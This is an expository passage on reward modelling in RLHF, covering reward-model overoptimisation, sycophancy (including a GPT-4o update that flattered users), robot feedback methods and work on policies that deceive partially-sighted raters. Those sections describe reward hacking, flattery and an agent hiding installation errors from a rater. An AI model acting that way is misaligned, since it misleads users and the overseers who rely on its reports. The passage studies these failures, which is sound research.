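Measuring how quality rises and then falls as a policy is optimised would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

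The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α describes the early gains and β how strongly over-optimisation erodes them. Picking the best of n replies has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

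The constants differ from one reward model to another. With α at 1 and β at 0.4, chosen only for illustration, the reinforcement learning formula gives:

| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 49 | 7.0 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The gain peaks at a divergence of 20, and by 148 the policy is no better than when it started. Under this formula, the gain always falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence where it peaks. For best-of-n, the multiple is four.

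Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α barely depended on the proxy's size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same data four times gave none.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A larger policy might have been expected to find the reward model's faults sooner. The larger policy also started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warned that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model could break all these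 patterns.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the gap, noise and extrapolation. If the proxy score is the true score plus random error, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for errors that happen to be positive. When the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. With well-behaved noise, true quality still rises, but more slowly, and it never falls. They think the fall comes mostly from extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model could learn to favor length. The policy could then write answers far longer than any the raters saw, at lengths where more text no longer helps.

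A larger KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Stopping early would have had the same effect. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings, though it fits Anthropic's suspicion that its own tiny penalty was unnecessary.

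KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n at the same quality, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. A safe limit for one method therefore can't be used to set the limit for the other.

### What later work confirms and limits

Direct preference optimisation can also be trained too far, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's replies to the human answers in the dataset. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate. It did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length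 is only one of the shortcuts a policy can learn.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026. In their idealised setting, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. The data reveal nothing about any others, so the best possible policy picks the best of those that raters have judged. The expected best of n draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of log n.

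More comparisons therefore raise this ceiling only slightly. If every reply is relevant to every prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 10%. The formula also implies that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Divergence beyond that budget gives the policy more room to exploit errors without raising the ceiling.

To test the formula, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, trained proxies on them, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. Growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fitted much worse. The advantage of the square root of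 log M was clearer with larger proxies.

Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted replies from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so their budget should not be read as a setting for PPO. All their labels also came from a model. Their formula and Gao's address the easier half of the problem, in which a reward model imperfectly copies a known standard.

### Fresh comparisons from fresh policies

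If reward models fail on replies unlike those in their training data, one remedy is to collect comparisons of such replies. Bai and colleagues had raters talk to their best current policy, whose replies tended to score highly. They mixed the new comparisons with the old, trained a new reward model, and trained a new policy against it. They called this online training, although each round started a new model instead of continuing to train the last one.

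Reinforcement learning narrows what a model is likely to write, which could have made the data too uniform. The team therefore gave raters several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

Raters clearly preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained only on the earlier data. But its training also used about 20% more comparisons, a reward model that could read longer conversations, and better settings. To isolate the benefit of the new data, the researchers trained two chatbots with identical settings, for helpfulness only. One used about 44,000 comparisons of replies from the initial models. The other used the same total, with about 15,000 each from the initial models, best-of-several selection, and online policies. Raters clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture.

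The improvement therefore came from which replies raters had compared. The experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the online policies, because the mixture contained just as many comparisons of replies chosen by best-of-several selection, which finds good replies with much less work.

Gao's formula gives an estimate of what repetition might achieve. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the distances add up and the constants stay the same, the gain becomes

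R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example above, one round at a divergence of 100 gives a gain of 0.79, and two rounds covering the same distance give 3.56. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for many rounds, because it implies that each round could reach its own peak and ten rounds would give ten times the best gain from one. The formula still shows that collecting fresh data each round reduces the part of the loss that grows with distance, but not the part due to ordinary noise, which is already included in α.

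### Sycophancy

Gao's gold model was correct by definition, but human raters can approve of the wrong thing, as they did when a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object. Even if a reward model predicted their approval perfectly, a policy trained against it would learn the behaviour they had mistakenly approved. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted, is this kind of over-optimisation, because approval rises while the quality it was supposed to indicate falls.

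The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

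The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI was assessing its own update at an early stage, and it gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

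OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good results. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect that the model has learned to be liked, for the same reason that two reward models trained on the same raters can miss a shared fault. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

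#### How much raters reward agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured the raters' side of this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade how much each reply agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons, including Anthropic's from 2022.

| Comparisons | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
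| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by the site's users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters leaned towards agreement, but not strongly, and often when the user was right. Cases where the user was wrong are more informative. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in Anthropic's data, and Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The preference for agreement evidently depends a great deal on who the raters are and what question they answer.

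A weak preference can still produce a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let a be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight λ,

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(a, e^(r/λ)) / Z

where r is the reward, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the covariance is over the starting model's replies. When optimisation is gentle, agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. When it is strong, the highest scores dominate, and a few agreeing replies with exceptional scores can reverse the result.

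In Anthropic's data, leaving out ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.35. If agreeing replies have that advantage on some false claim, and the starting model agrees with the claim 30% of the time, the ideal policy agrees 38% of the time with a penalty weight of 1 and 93% of the time with a weight of 0.1. Actual training stops short of the ideal, and the real gap varies by claim, but the calculation shows how a small average bias in the comparisons can produce a large bias in the policy. If the starting model never agrees with the claim, the ideal policy never does either.

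Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than a comparable one without that training.

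They suggest that the bias may be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since people tend to favour answers that match their own mistakes. Anthropic's raters did both. Having different people write the prompts and rate the replies would test this conjecture. A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy at its starting level. This method needs a reliable way to detect endorsement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector.

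#### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Three separate benchmarks measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, adopts the user's opinions, and flatters users who ask for personal advice.

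Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training began. After the stage in which models imitate example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice benchmark, for example, SmolLM3 went from 41% to 77% while learning from example answers, then fell to 74%. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's opinion score, which rose from 82% to 94% during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, a stage that uses no human preferences.

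This is good evidence against blaming human raters alone. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning against a reward model, because all three projects used direct methods such as DPO for the preference stage. The models also differ from GPT-4o, whose users saw sycophancy increase sharply after a single update that had changed the reward.

Preference data can also make a model more sycophantic even when no rater asked for sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained with DPO on neutral-looking comparisons became more sycophantic when the model that wrote the chosen replies was more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected ones. The signal was spread throughout the data, so deleting a few bad examples would not remove it.

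AI feedback can also train a model to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead an automated judge to reward agreement. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. With no further training, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

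These results indicate that training for approval amplifies sycophancy but is not its only source. Developers also have to watch the example answers, the rubrics and the personal information in the prompt, as well as the preference comparisons.

Sycophancy remained common in 2026. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when they involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility.

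### The rest of the conversation

If each training episode ends after one reply, the policy isn't rewarded for how that reply affects later turns. Suppose a user makes a vague request. If the agent guesses what the user means, its reply scores 1, but the exchange becomes confused and its next reply scores 0. If it asks a clarifying question, that reply scores 0, but its next reply is well informed and scores 3. The question earns a higher total over the two turns, but training on single replies favours the guess.

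The same blind spot affects sycophancy. Giving in to a user's objection may please the user immediately, even if the model had already given the correct answer. In tests by Yang and colleagues, users objected up to four times with increasing force, finally citing sources. The finished models gave up correct answers at rates between 43% and 68%.

Training on single replies also leaves the policy unprepared for conversations in which it wrote the earlier replies itself. Bai and colleagues found this while investigating why their reward model had overestimated the improvement that raters would see. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had helped write, whereas in the human tests the models under comparison wrote every assistant turn. When the researchers ran the reward model on the conversations from those tests, its estimates were considerably closer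 to the raters' judgements. The change in conversations therefore explained a good part of the apparent over-optimisation. The rest remained whether they used the reward model's scores or only its choice of the better reply.

The team planned to train later policies over several turns of dialogue. Each turn needs a reply from the user, and people are too slow to provide these during training, so the team proposed using a language model to imitate the user.

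Sparrow's self-play used the policy's own statements to start later episodes. This trained the policy to continue conversations like those it would produce in use, including awkward ones that followed from its own mistakes. It is unclear how much this helped, because Glaese and colleagues compared different training data and rewards but did not isolate the effect of self-play. Even with self-play, the policy got no credit for a clarifying question that improved its next answer, because each statement earned only its own score.

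Giving that credit means either adding up rewards over the conversation or judging the whole conversation at the end. Both make learning harder, because one score covers many replies and much of it depends on what the user writes. The policy can also learn to exploit the simulated user if that user is easier to satisfy than a person, or thanks the agent for a confident wrong answer. Glaese and colleagues suggested training a group of simulated users, each designed to probe a different aspect of the agent, so that the policy would gain less from exploiting any one user's weaknesses.

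## What changes when the judge watches behaviour instead of reading replies

Raters can easily compare two chatbot replies because both answer the same message, every word is visible, much of the quality is apparent immediately, and a bad reply can be thrown away. None of these conditions reliably holds when someone asks a robot to set a cup down nearby.

### Four assumptions and a cup

When two clips of behaviour begin in different situations, a rater who picks the one with the better outcome may be rewarding a lucky starting position. For example, one robot may start with the cup already above the table and set it down, while another starts with the cup behind a chair across the room and brings it halfway. The second robot may have done the harder part. Christiano and colleagues faced this problem in 2017. They did not assume they could reset the simulator to any state, so paired clips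 generally began in different situations. They told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen", to count only what they saw, and to ignore how the agent got into its starting situation. If an Atari player was already dead when the clip began, its play counted as average, but a death on screen counted as bad.

Raters also see less of a robot's behaviour on camera than they see of a reply on a page. The camera may show one side of the cup but not how hard the gripper is squeezing it. The standard versions of the 2017 robot tasks penalised large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because raters could not see torques. This made the experiment fairer, though a real robot trained without such a penalty might crack the cup.

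The quality of a behaviour can also take time to show. A cup left overhanging the table's edge looks fine until someone bumps the table, and a clip of an arm reaching towards a cup may not show whether the reach was good. Replies can have delayed effects too, but a reader can check much of a reply immediately.

A bad sample from a robot can also do physical damage, such as breaking a cup, and the robot can't practise faster than real time. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) confined their robot's gripper to a space 35 cm square and 15 cm high and ended some episodes early for safety. Precautions like these probably also leave a reward model with few examples of serious failure.

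### Forms of feedback

| Form | What the rater does | What it assumes about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | Picks the better of two complete attempts | Can remember and weigh everything that happened |
| Short segments | Picks the better of two clips | Can judge part of an attempt without seeing the rest |
| Live approval | Approves or disapproves while the agent acts | Reacts promptly, by a standard the algorithm expects |
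| Reward curves | Draws the agent's progress over a recording | Can tell which of two moments is closer to the goal |
| Physical corrections | Pushes or guides the robot | Intervenes on purpose, in roughly the right direction |

#### Episodes and segments

A rater who watches whole episodes sees how each attempt turned out, but has to judge every movement in it with a single choice. Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips instead. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as an earlier project that used whole trajectories, in less than ten times the human time.

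Clips can also be too short. Raters needed a while to understand any scene, so very short clips saved little time, and single frames would have required many more comparisons to match the results. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length. They also assumed that raters answered at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that a rater would prefer a clip could not exceed 95%, however large the gap in scores.

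A choice between two clips still doesn't show the reason for it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, a reward model can fit the data perfectly by learning to prefer red. The researchers therefore ask people for a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories, and training makes differences along that direction explain the choice. When the researchers swapped the colours or made similar changes, using reasons this way improved reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times over methods that didn't.

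#### Live approval

In Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008), a person watches the agent and rewards or punishes its actions as they happen. The agent learns to predict this feedback and takes the action it expects to be rated highest. Knox and Stone assume the person has already considered the consequences, so the agent doesn't plan ahead. In Tetris, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best agents that trained without a person. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to agents that see images, and people could train them within minutes.

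TAMER works best if the same action always earns the same approval, but people's standards change. Suppose a robot usually drops the cup from 10 cm above the table. A rater approves when it first lets go at 5 cm, but once it does so every time, the rater expects better and may disapprove. A network that predicts one number for that action will end up with a value between the two ratings. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports experiments in which people's feedback depended on the agent's current policy.

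That paper's algorithm, COACH, treats approval as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the policy usually does. Disapproving of the 5 cm drop then makes sense once the robot can do better. The researchers used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. But people may not give this kind of feedback either. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH with feedback that expressed reward, advantage or whether the action was the right one. They found that COACH could behave sub-optimally with all three, and proposed a variant and proved that it converges for each.

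#### Reward curves

Live feedback requires someone to be there while the robot practises. Cabi and colleagues instead had people annotate recordings afterwards. The rater moves through a video while drawing a curve, with values between 0 and 1, that shows how close the robot seems to its goal. The top of the range is reserved for success. One person can annotate hundreds of frames a minute this way.

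Raters agreed well about which moments in an episode were better, but they often used the scale differently. The team therefore trained the reward model mainly on how raters ranked the moments. If a rater drew one frame more than 0.2 above another from the same episode, the model was trained to score it at least 0.1 higher. A second loss term trained it to separate successful frames from unsuccessful ones. Comparing moments within one episode, as other projects do, also avoids the problem of different starting positions.

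The team drew curves for 894 episodes of a lifting task and 1,201 of a stacking task, then used the reward models to score about 38,000 stored episodes, most of which no one had annotated. Policies trained on this stored data lifted a green block in 80% of trials and stacked it on a red one in 60%, though each figure comes from only ten starting positions. Early reward models also gave high scores to some undesired behaviour, which the team called "delusions". People drew curves for episodes that showed this behaviour, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy, usually two or three times. Curves suit tasks with steady progress towards a goal, such as placing a cup, but not tasks where speed matters or repetitive ones such as walking.

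#### Physical corrections

A person standing next to the robot can also push its arm away from the edge of the table. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance and return to their original path once the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treat the push as evidence of what the person wants, and use it to update the robot's objective during the task. Since people push imprecisely, the method also tries to limit what the robot learns by accident. For example, a person moving the arm away from the edge might also raise it slightly without caring about its height.

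Several pushes may also serve a single goal. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that earlier online methods did not consider how one correction related to the next. Someone who pushes a robot's arm sideways and then down may have wanted the cup lower all along, but had to steer it round a plate first.

### What a choice between clips expresses

Christiano and colleagues' reward model scores every step of a clip, adds up the scores, and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. This assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return and argue that people judge by something else, the clip's regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible course. When actions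 have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from that point on.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step until the cup is in place, and 1 more for bumping a vase. In clip A, the robot carries the cup two steps closer to the goal and bumps a vase, where avoiding the vase would have lost at least as many points. In clip B, it starts nearer the goal but carries the cup two steps in the wrong direction.

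| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the goal, start to end | 6 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| V(start) | −7 | −3 |
| V(end) | −4 | −5 |
| Regret | −7 − (−3 − 4) = 0 | −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4 |

If people judge by partial return, 73% should prefer clip B, but if they judge by regret, 98% should prefer clip A. The second result seems much more likely. Regret also accounts for unequal starting positions, because it compares each clip with the best that was possible from its own start.

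When results depend partly on luck, the general definition uses an action's expected result instead of its actual result. Buying a lottery ticket is then a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas partial return favours buying the winning ticket.

To find out how people judge behaviour, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery, with every gain and cost given in dollars. The volunteers then compared pairs of three-step clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model fit these choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so the regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and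 partial return 54%.

With few comparisons, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model. With many comparisons, both did, though the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial return model.

This was a simple game whose rewards the volunteers already knew. To judge by regret, a rater must recognise good decisions, which is harder when a robot's arm moves very differently from a human one. The instructions probably matter too, because telling raters to count only what they see, as the 2017 contractors were told, comes close to asking for partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface can steer them towards one or the other.

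#### When a constant changes the goal

Knox and colleagues also proved that partial return can leave the goal undetermined even with unlimited comparisons. In dialogue, adding the same number to every score for a prompt is harmless. But suppose a reward model adds 2 to the score of every step the robot takes. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. However, each step now gains 1 point instead of losing 1, so the robot scores highest by never putting the cup down.

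This can happen whenever the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. The regret model doesn't have this problem, because a constant that changes the best course also changes which clips have the least regret. Knox and colleagues think the problem may partly explain why researchers often make every episode the same length, as Christiano's team did.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

Training that assumes partial return has worked well, and this needs explaining if people actually judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that such training learns something useful that is mistaken for reward. Regret can be added up step by step, as reward can, so the same network and loss will fit either. If raters judge by regret, the network learns each action's optimal advantage, which is 0 for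 a best action and negative for any other. In the cup task without a vase, a step closer scores 0, standing still scores −1, and a step away scores −2.

Using these numbers as rewards does no harm if they are exact. The best achievable total is 0 from every position, and the robot gets it by always choosing a best action. The robot can also learn faster, because it can tell immediately from each number whether an action was right, while the original reward was −1 for every step in any direction. But reinforcement learning isn't needed, since the robot could take the action with the highest number each time.

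But a learned score can still be off by a constant. If the network adds 1.5 to every step's score, a step closer now earns 1.5 and a step away costs 0.5, so a robot gains 1 point each time it moves the cup forwards and back. A robot that maximises its total score will do this forever, though one that only picks the highest-scoring action at each step will still deliver the cup.

Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the scores in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, with a program making choices based on regret. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference went the way they had predicted from whether such loops earned or lost points. Adding steps with a reward fixed at 0 after the end of an episode moved the learned scores closer to the correct zero but did not fully fix them.

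#### What this implies for dialogue

The argument also changes how we can interpret chatbot training. Standard RLHF treats each reply as a complete episode, even though the conversation continues. If the score is a reward, this ignores the reply's later effects, a choice Knox and colleagues call unexplained. If the score is an advantage, the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The code is the same in both cases. But advantage scores already include later consequences, so a developer who wanted to add up rewards over several turns would need to learn the reward itself.

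This makes sense of the method, but it depends on raters foreseeing those consequences. A clarifying question gets a high score only if the rater realises that it will improve the next answer. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a delivery game, where looking ahead is much easier than in conversation. The success of chatbots doesn't show whether people judge by regret or by partial return either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a derivation of the usual language-model training from either assumption, and says that partial return remains attractive because it simplifies reward learning.

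### Judging what the camera shows

Partial return and regret both assume that raters know what happened in the clip. But in OpenAI's 2017 experiment, raters mistook a simulated hand in front of an object for one grasping it, because a flat image doesn't show depth. Sycophancy also depends on mistaken approval, but in this case a side view would have corrected the raters.

A more suspicious rater might not have helped. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points and the false grasp 0, and that real attempts succeed half the time and visibly fail otherwise. A rater who trusts the image gives real attempts an average of 5 points and the false grasp 10, because it always looks successful. A rater who thinks only half of successful-looking images show real grasps gives them 2.5 and 5. Doubt lowers both scores in the same proportion, so the false grasp still scores higher.

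*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem in general. In its model, the policy has access to the full state of the world, while the rater sees only an observation, such as an image. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and chooses between trajectories according to their expected returns under that belief. If the learning algorithm assumes the rater saw everything, it trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater instead of how good it is.

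They call the amount by which a rater overrates a trajectory its overestimation error, and the amount by which a rater underrates it its underestimation error. Averaged over a policy's behaviour,

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

They then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy's overestimation and its apparent return are both higher.
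- Overjustification: the policy's underestimation is lower, but so is its true return. It makes a better impression at the expense of the task.

A robot that pretends to grasp the cup is an example of the first. A robot that wastes time holding every cup up to the camera to prove it has grasped it could be an example of the second.

The main theorem covers cases where the same state always produces the same observation. If a policy that looks best is not truly best, and a truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be greater. It must therefore have higher overestimation, lower underestimation or both. The result also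 applies to direct preference optimisation, because that method learns from the same choices.

Lang and colleagues illustrate these failures with a software agent whose rater sees only a log. In one case, the agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation, and training rewards it for doing so if the rater isn't suspicious enough. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a rater who is too suspicious teaches the agent to produce long logs that people don't want to read. In small simulations, the agent's behaviour changed at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted.

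#### Possible remedies

If developers know what the rater believes after each observation, they can build those beliefs into training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three versions, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not reveal what the rater wants. If a real and a false grasp always produce the same image, and the rater thinks each equally likely, comparisons reveal only their average value. Valuing the real grasp at 10 and the false one at 0 fits the rater's choices as well as the reverse, and more comparisons won't show which is right. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty ambiguity. They prove that when there is none, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors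 in the learned return. Actual raters are harder to model because nobody forms a belief about every detail of a scene. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

Other remedies give raters more information. Developers could collect many judgements from a partial view and add a few from a full view, which take more effort to get. Raters could also question the policy about what they can't see, but no one yet knows how to ensure its answers are truthful. A second camera would show depth, like the lines OpenAI added to the simulated hand's scene. Raters would still need a force sensor to know how hard a real gripper was squeezing the cup.

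## Human feedback for agents in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, a program can restore the starting position and dropping a cup does no real damage, but free-form episodes are still hard to compare with each other. DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* addresses this by comparing moments within a single episode.

### Marking progress in the Playhouse

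The Playhouse is a simulated house with furniture, toys, food and other movable objects. Two players share it. The "setter" gives instructions and asks questions, and the "solver" responds by walking around, handling objects and answering in words. Setters sometimes invented their own tasks and sometimes followed a prompt, such as one telling them to ask the solver to hand them something. Some prompts added a condition, such as referring to objects by their colour.

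The agent always played the solver, and it first learned to imitate people in that role. The researchers then recorded people giving the agent instructions. In some sessions a second person watched the agent's view, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back. These recordings show a mistake and its correction in the same episode, while recordings of two people mostly show long stretches of good behaviour. The raters judged all these kinds of recording.

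Raters watched a video of what the solver saw, along with the dialogue. They could move back and forth through it, and they clicked to mark moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom, raters should give positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf, and negative marks for picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking objects over. Wrong answers to questions also counted as negative, and relevant questions, such as asking which of two balls the setter meant, counted as positive.

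The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes total about 30,000 hours of play. Most episodes had only one rater, so the data contain little information about how often raters disagreed.

### Turning marks into a reward

A positive mark implies a comparison, because the rater prefers the situation after the marked moment to the situation before it. The researchers call their method inter-temporal Bradley–Terry modelling, since it applies the usual formula to two times instead of two replies. A network reads all the images and dialogue up to time t and outputs a number, the utility U(t). For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂ in the same episode, the loss depends on the marks between them:

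only positive marks: loss = −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

only negative marks: loss = −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂))

no marks: loss = C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))²

Here σ is the logistic function. The last case, weighted by C, keeps the utility steady while nothing notable happens. Training ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. These formulas follow the pseudocode in the paper's appendix because the equation in the main text uses an unusual sign convention.

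The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

reward = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Suppose a setter asks for a tissue roll to go in the bath tub, and the network gives these utilities:

| What has just happened | Utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The setter has given the instruction | 0 | – |
| The agent picks up the roll | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The agent carries it into the bathroom | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| The agent drops it on the floor | 0.9 | −0.6 |

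The rewards add up to 0.9, the final utility minus the starting one, because the intermediate utilities cancel out. The utilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the gap of 1.5 between the start and the arrival in the bathroom implies an 82% chance that a rater would prefer the later moment.

Because these gains and losses cancel, the agent earns little reward from pointless loops. If it picks the roll up from the bathroom floor, it gains 0.6, and if it drops the roll again, it loses 0.6. If it were rewarded for every pick-up and not penalized for drops, it would learn to repeat this indefinitely. Knox and colleagues found that a constant added to scores for single steps could also create such loops, but a constant added to every utility can't, because it disappears in the subtraction.

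The gain and loss don't cancel exactly, because the team discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step. A loss ten steps away counts two-thirds as much as an equal gain now, so picking up the roll and dropping it ten steps later is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. But keeping it is worth the full 0.6, so the agent still has no reason to drop it.

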